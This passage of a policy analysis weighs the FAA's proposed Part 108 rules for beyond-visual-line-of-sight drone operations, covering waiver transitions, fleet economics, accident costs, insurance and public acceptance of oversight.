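This is one reason industry officials call the rule a starting point for commercial scale, as Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reports. Manufacturers, operators and data service providers will still need approvals, and the FAA will have to train inspectors. The agency plans to create a specialised inspector workforce for drones and says it has shown it can "do more with less". CSIS is more worried about a shortage of inspectors, and warns that routine flights without enough inspection could damage public confidence.

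Uncertainty about the rules also means a company may buy the wrong drone. The proposal would accept only aircraft made in the US or in a country whose airworthiness agreement with the US covers drones. Furchtgott-Roth, a Heritage Foundation researcher who commented in a personal capacity, believes very few countries have such an agreement. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US radio equipment, has separately restricted foreign-made drones, and some of its exemptions end on 1 January 2027. These restrictions concern security and industrial policy rather than human oversight, but they could delay purchases just as much.

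Delay can also make flying less safe. Furchtgott-Roth points out that agricultural flying in the US had 60 accidents in 2024, 13 of them fatal. When a spraying drone crashes in a field, there is no pilot on board who could be killed. The safety benefit of using drones depends on how many crewed flights they replace and whether they hit any of the remaining crewed aircraft.

### Operators who already have waivers

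The proposal contains little about companies that already fly drones beyond visual line of sight. Crenshaw quotes the FAA as expecting them to switch to Part 108 "when their exemptions expire, and a reasonable transition can occur", but an exemption may expire before or after a reasonable transition becomes possible.

For example, an inspection company's waiver might expire in June 2027, before any manufacturer has gained acceptance for a suitable drone. Even with a safe record, trained staff and customers, the company could not legally keep flying out of sight unless the FAA renewed the waiver.

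CSIS describes Part 108 as a complement to Part 107, but Furchtgott-Roth thinks the proposal could rule out new BVLOS waivers under Part 107 for deliveries, farming and surveying. She wants the FAA to keep granting them, especially for drones that don't qualify under the new rule. The Chamber wants all existing approvals for operators and aircraft to remain valid.

Zoldi reports in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* that experts at an industry summit still saw a substantial gap between what the FAA already approves and what its proposed rule would permit. For example, some current waivers let police and fire departments fly anywhere in the country, subject to conditions, while the proposal would require approval for each operating area. It would also prohibit hand flying. Crenshaw welcomes automation for the flight to an emergency but says the operator must be able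 to move the drone freely once it arrives, perhaps to look behind a building.

Keeping every old approval forever would protect established companies from newcomers that had to meet stricter standards, and it could keep older drones in service after safer ones became available. The FAA could instead extend each waiver until a comparable drone has been on sale under Part 108 for a year or two. Operators would have time to switch, but they couldn't postpone the change indefinitely.

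Commercial UAV News expects the FAA to keep the basic structure of its proposal and add some relief during the transition, because that is how it handled earlier drone rules. After receiving tens of thousands of comments on its remote identification rule, the FAA kept the main requirement but dropped the part that relied on a network connection. A much larger change, such as a new route for hand-flown drones, might require another consultation. Small operators would then have to decide whether a better rule is worth a longer wait.

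### Large fleets and small operators

Operators of large automated fleets would gain most from the proposal. They could replace certified pilots with staff they train themselves, and one approval could cover many similar flights. They could also most easily afford safety managers and data services.

Small businesses that depend on a skilled pilot would gain least. DroneXL (2025) reported that Pilot Institute, a training company, warned the rule could cut off thousands of current operators while favouring large, well-funded companies. Most of these operators could still fly within sight under Part 107. The rule would mainly hurt those that already have waivers or hope to start flying farther away.

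Furchtgott-Roth supports dropping the pilot certificate because, she argues, licensing raises costs and often fails to improve safety. But she also objects to the ban on manual control, since most drones still need considerable human guidance. The FAA could therefore drop the certificate requirement and still allow manual control. An operator might then fly manually after company training, though this would again raise the question of who checks the operator's skill.

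Commercial UAV News suggests an "Uber for drones", in which a central company would handle compliance, insurance and data services for independent pilots. If 50 pilots shared the $100,000 fixed cost from the earlier example, each would pay $2,000 over five years. They would still need drones that qualified, and would probably have to pay the company a commission.

The platform would also need real control over safety. Its operations supervisor would have final authority over flights by contractors in different towns, some of whom the supervisor might never have met. If the platform merely lent contractors its permit, it would be responsible for their flights but know less about each one than the small business it replaced.

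### The cost of an accident

The expected cost of accidents can exceed the cost of supervision. With the values used earlier for a suburb, a delivery drone that crashes once every 10,000 hours kills an average of 1.5 people per million flight hours. If compensation is $10 million per death, the expected cost is $15 per flight hour, or $3.75 per delivery at four deliveries an hour. That is five times the cost of supervision at 20 drones per person.

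A company that goes from 10 drones per supervisor to 20 saves 75 cents a delivery. If supervisors then miss more problems and the crash rate rises by 20%, expected compensation rises by 75 cents a delivery, which cancels the saving. Over farmland with a hundredth of the population, the same rise in the crash rate would add less than a cent. Regulators therefore have good reason to accept more drones per supervisor over fields than over houses.

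The company will take these costs into account only if it has to pay them, either directly or through insurance. Insurers need evidence about how often a drone crashes, and a short test programme provides little. An insurer that can't tell a drone that crashes once in 2,000 hours from one that crashes once in 10,000 will probably overcharge the operator of the safer drone.

According to Commercial UAV News, the proposed insurance, cybersecurity and reporting requirements are likely to increase premiums and administrative costs for small operators. This is plausible in the short term, but the article gives no premium figures. In the longer term, reliable accident reports could help insurers identify safe companies and charge them lower premiums.

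### Would people accept less oversight?

One argument for strict oversight is that people won't use or tolerate a service they don't trust. The think tank CSIS calls confidence in safety "a prerequisite for achieving scale". The argument is reasonable, but CSIS offers no measurements of how much oversight increases demand.

In a 2025 EASA survey, aviation professionals across Europe rated their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI. The average acceptance score was 4.4 out of 7, according to Airport Industry-News. Respondents rejected one scenario outright, so the average hides differences between the scenarios.

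Around two-thirds of respondents had reservations. They worried about privacy, accountability, safety, the limits of AI's performance and the loss of human skills. A majority wanted strong regulation and supervision by EASA and national authorities.

The survey gives little evidence of whether oversight would increase sales. Its respondents work in aviation, so they know more about safety than most passengers do, but some may also fear for their jobs. They were judging hypothetical systems, and someone who wants strict regulation might not buy a ticket even if the rules were strict. Airport Industry-News doesn't give the number of respondents.

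A better test would be to describe the same air taxi to two random groups of potential passengers and tell only one group that a person on the ground could intervene. If the group that was told was much more willing to fly at the same price, oversight would be worth money to the company. A third group could also be told how many other aircraft that person was watching, which might reduce the effect.

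People under a delivery route don't get to make this choice, since a neighbour's order can bring a drone over their garden. Safety supervision may not address some of their objections. The privacy group EPIC's *APA Comments* (2025) argue that the FAA must consider surveillance if BVLOS flights are to thrive. A safe, carefully supervised drone can still film someone sunbathing, and that person might care more about rules on what it can record and keep than about how many drones each supervisor oversees.

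Companies that follow the rules can also suffer when other drone operators break them. CSIS reports more than 2,800 drone incursions into restricted airspace near National Football League stadiums in the 2023 season, compared with about a dozen in 2017. Delivery companies probably caused few of these, but spectators can't easily tell whose drone is overhead. Better enforcement might solve this problem, but stricter certification of delivery companies wouldn't.

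The claim that oversight suppresses uptake is therefore strongest for approval costs, restrictions that don't match the risk, and delay. It is weak for supervision itself, at least in delivery, because one person can oversee several drones for a few dollars a parcel or less. Canada could provide a useful comparison because its BVLOS rules, due to take effect on 4 November 2025, expanded these flights while introducing new certifications for pilots and operators. If small Canadian companies grow quickly under those rules, the US will have less reason to think it must drop the pilot certificate to increase uptake.
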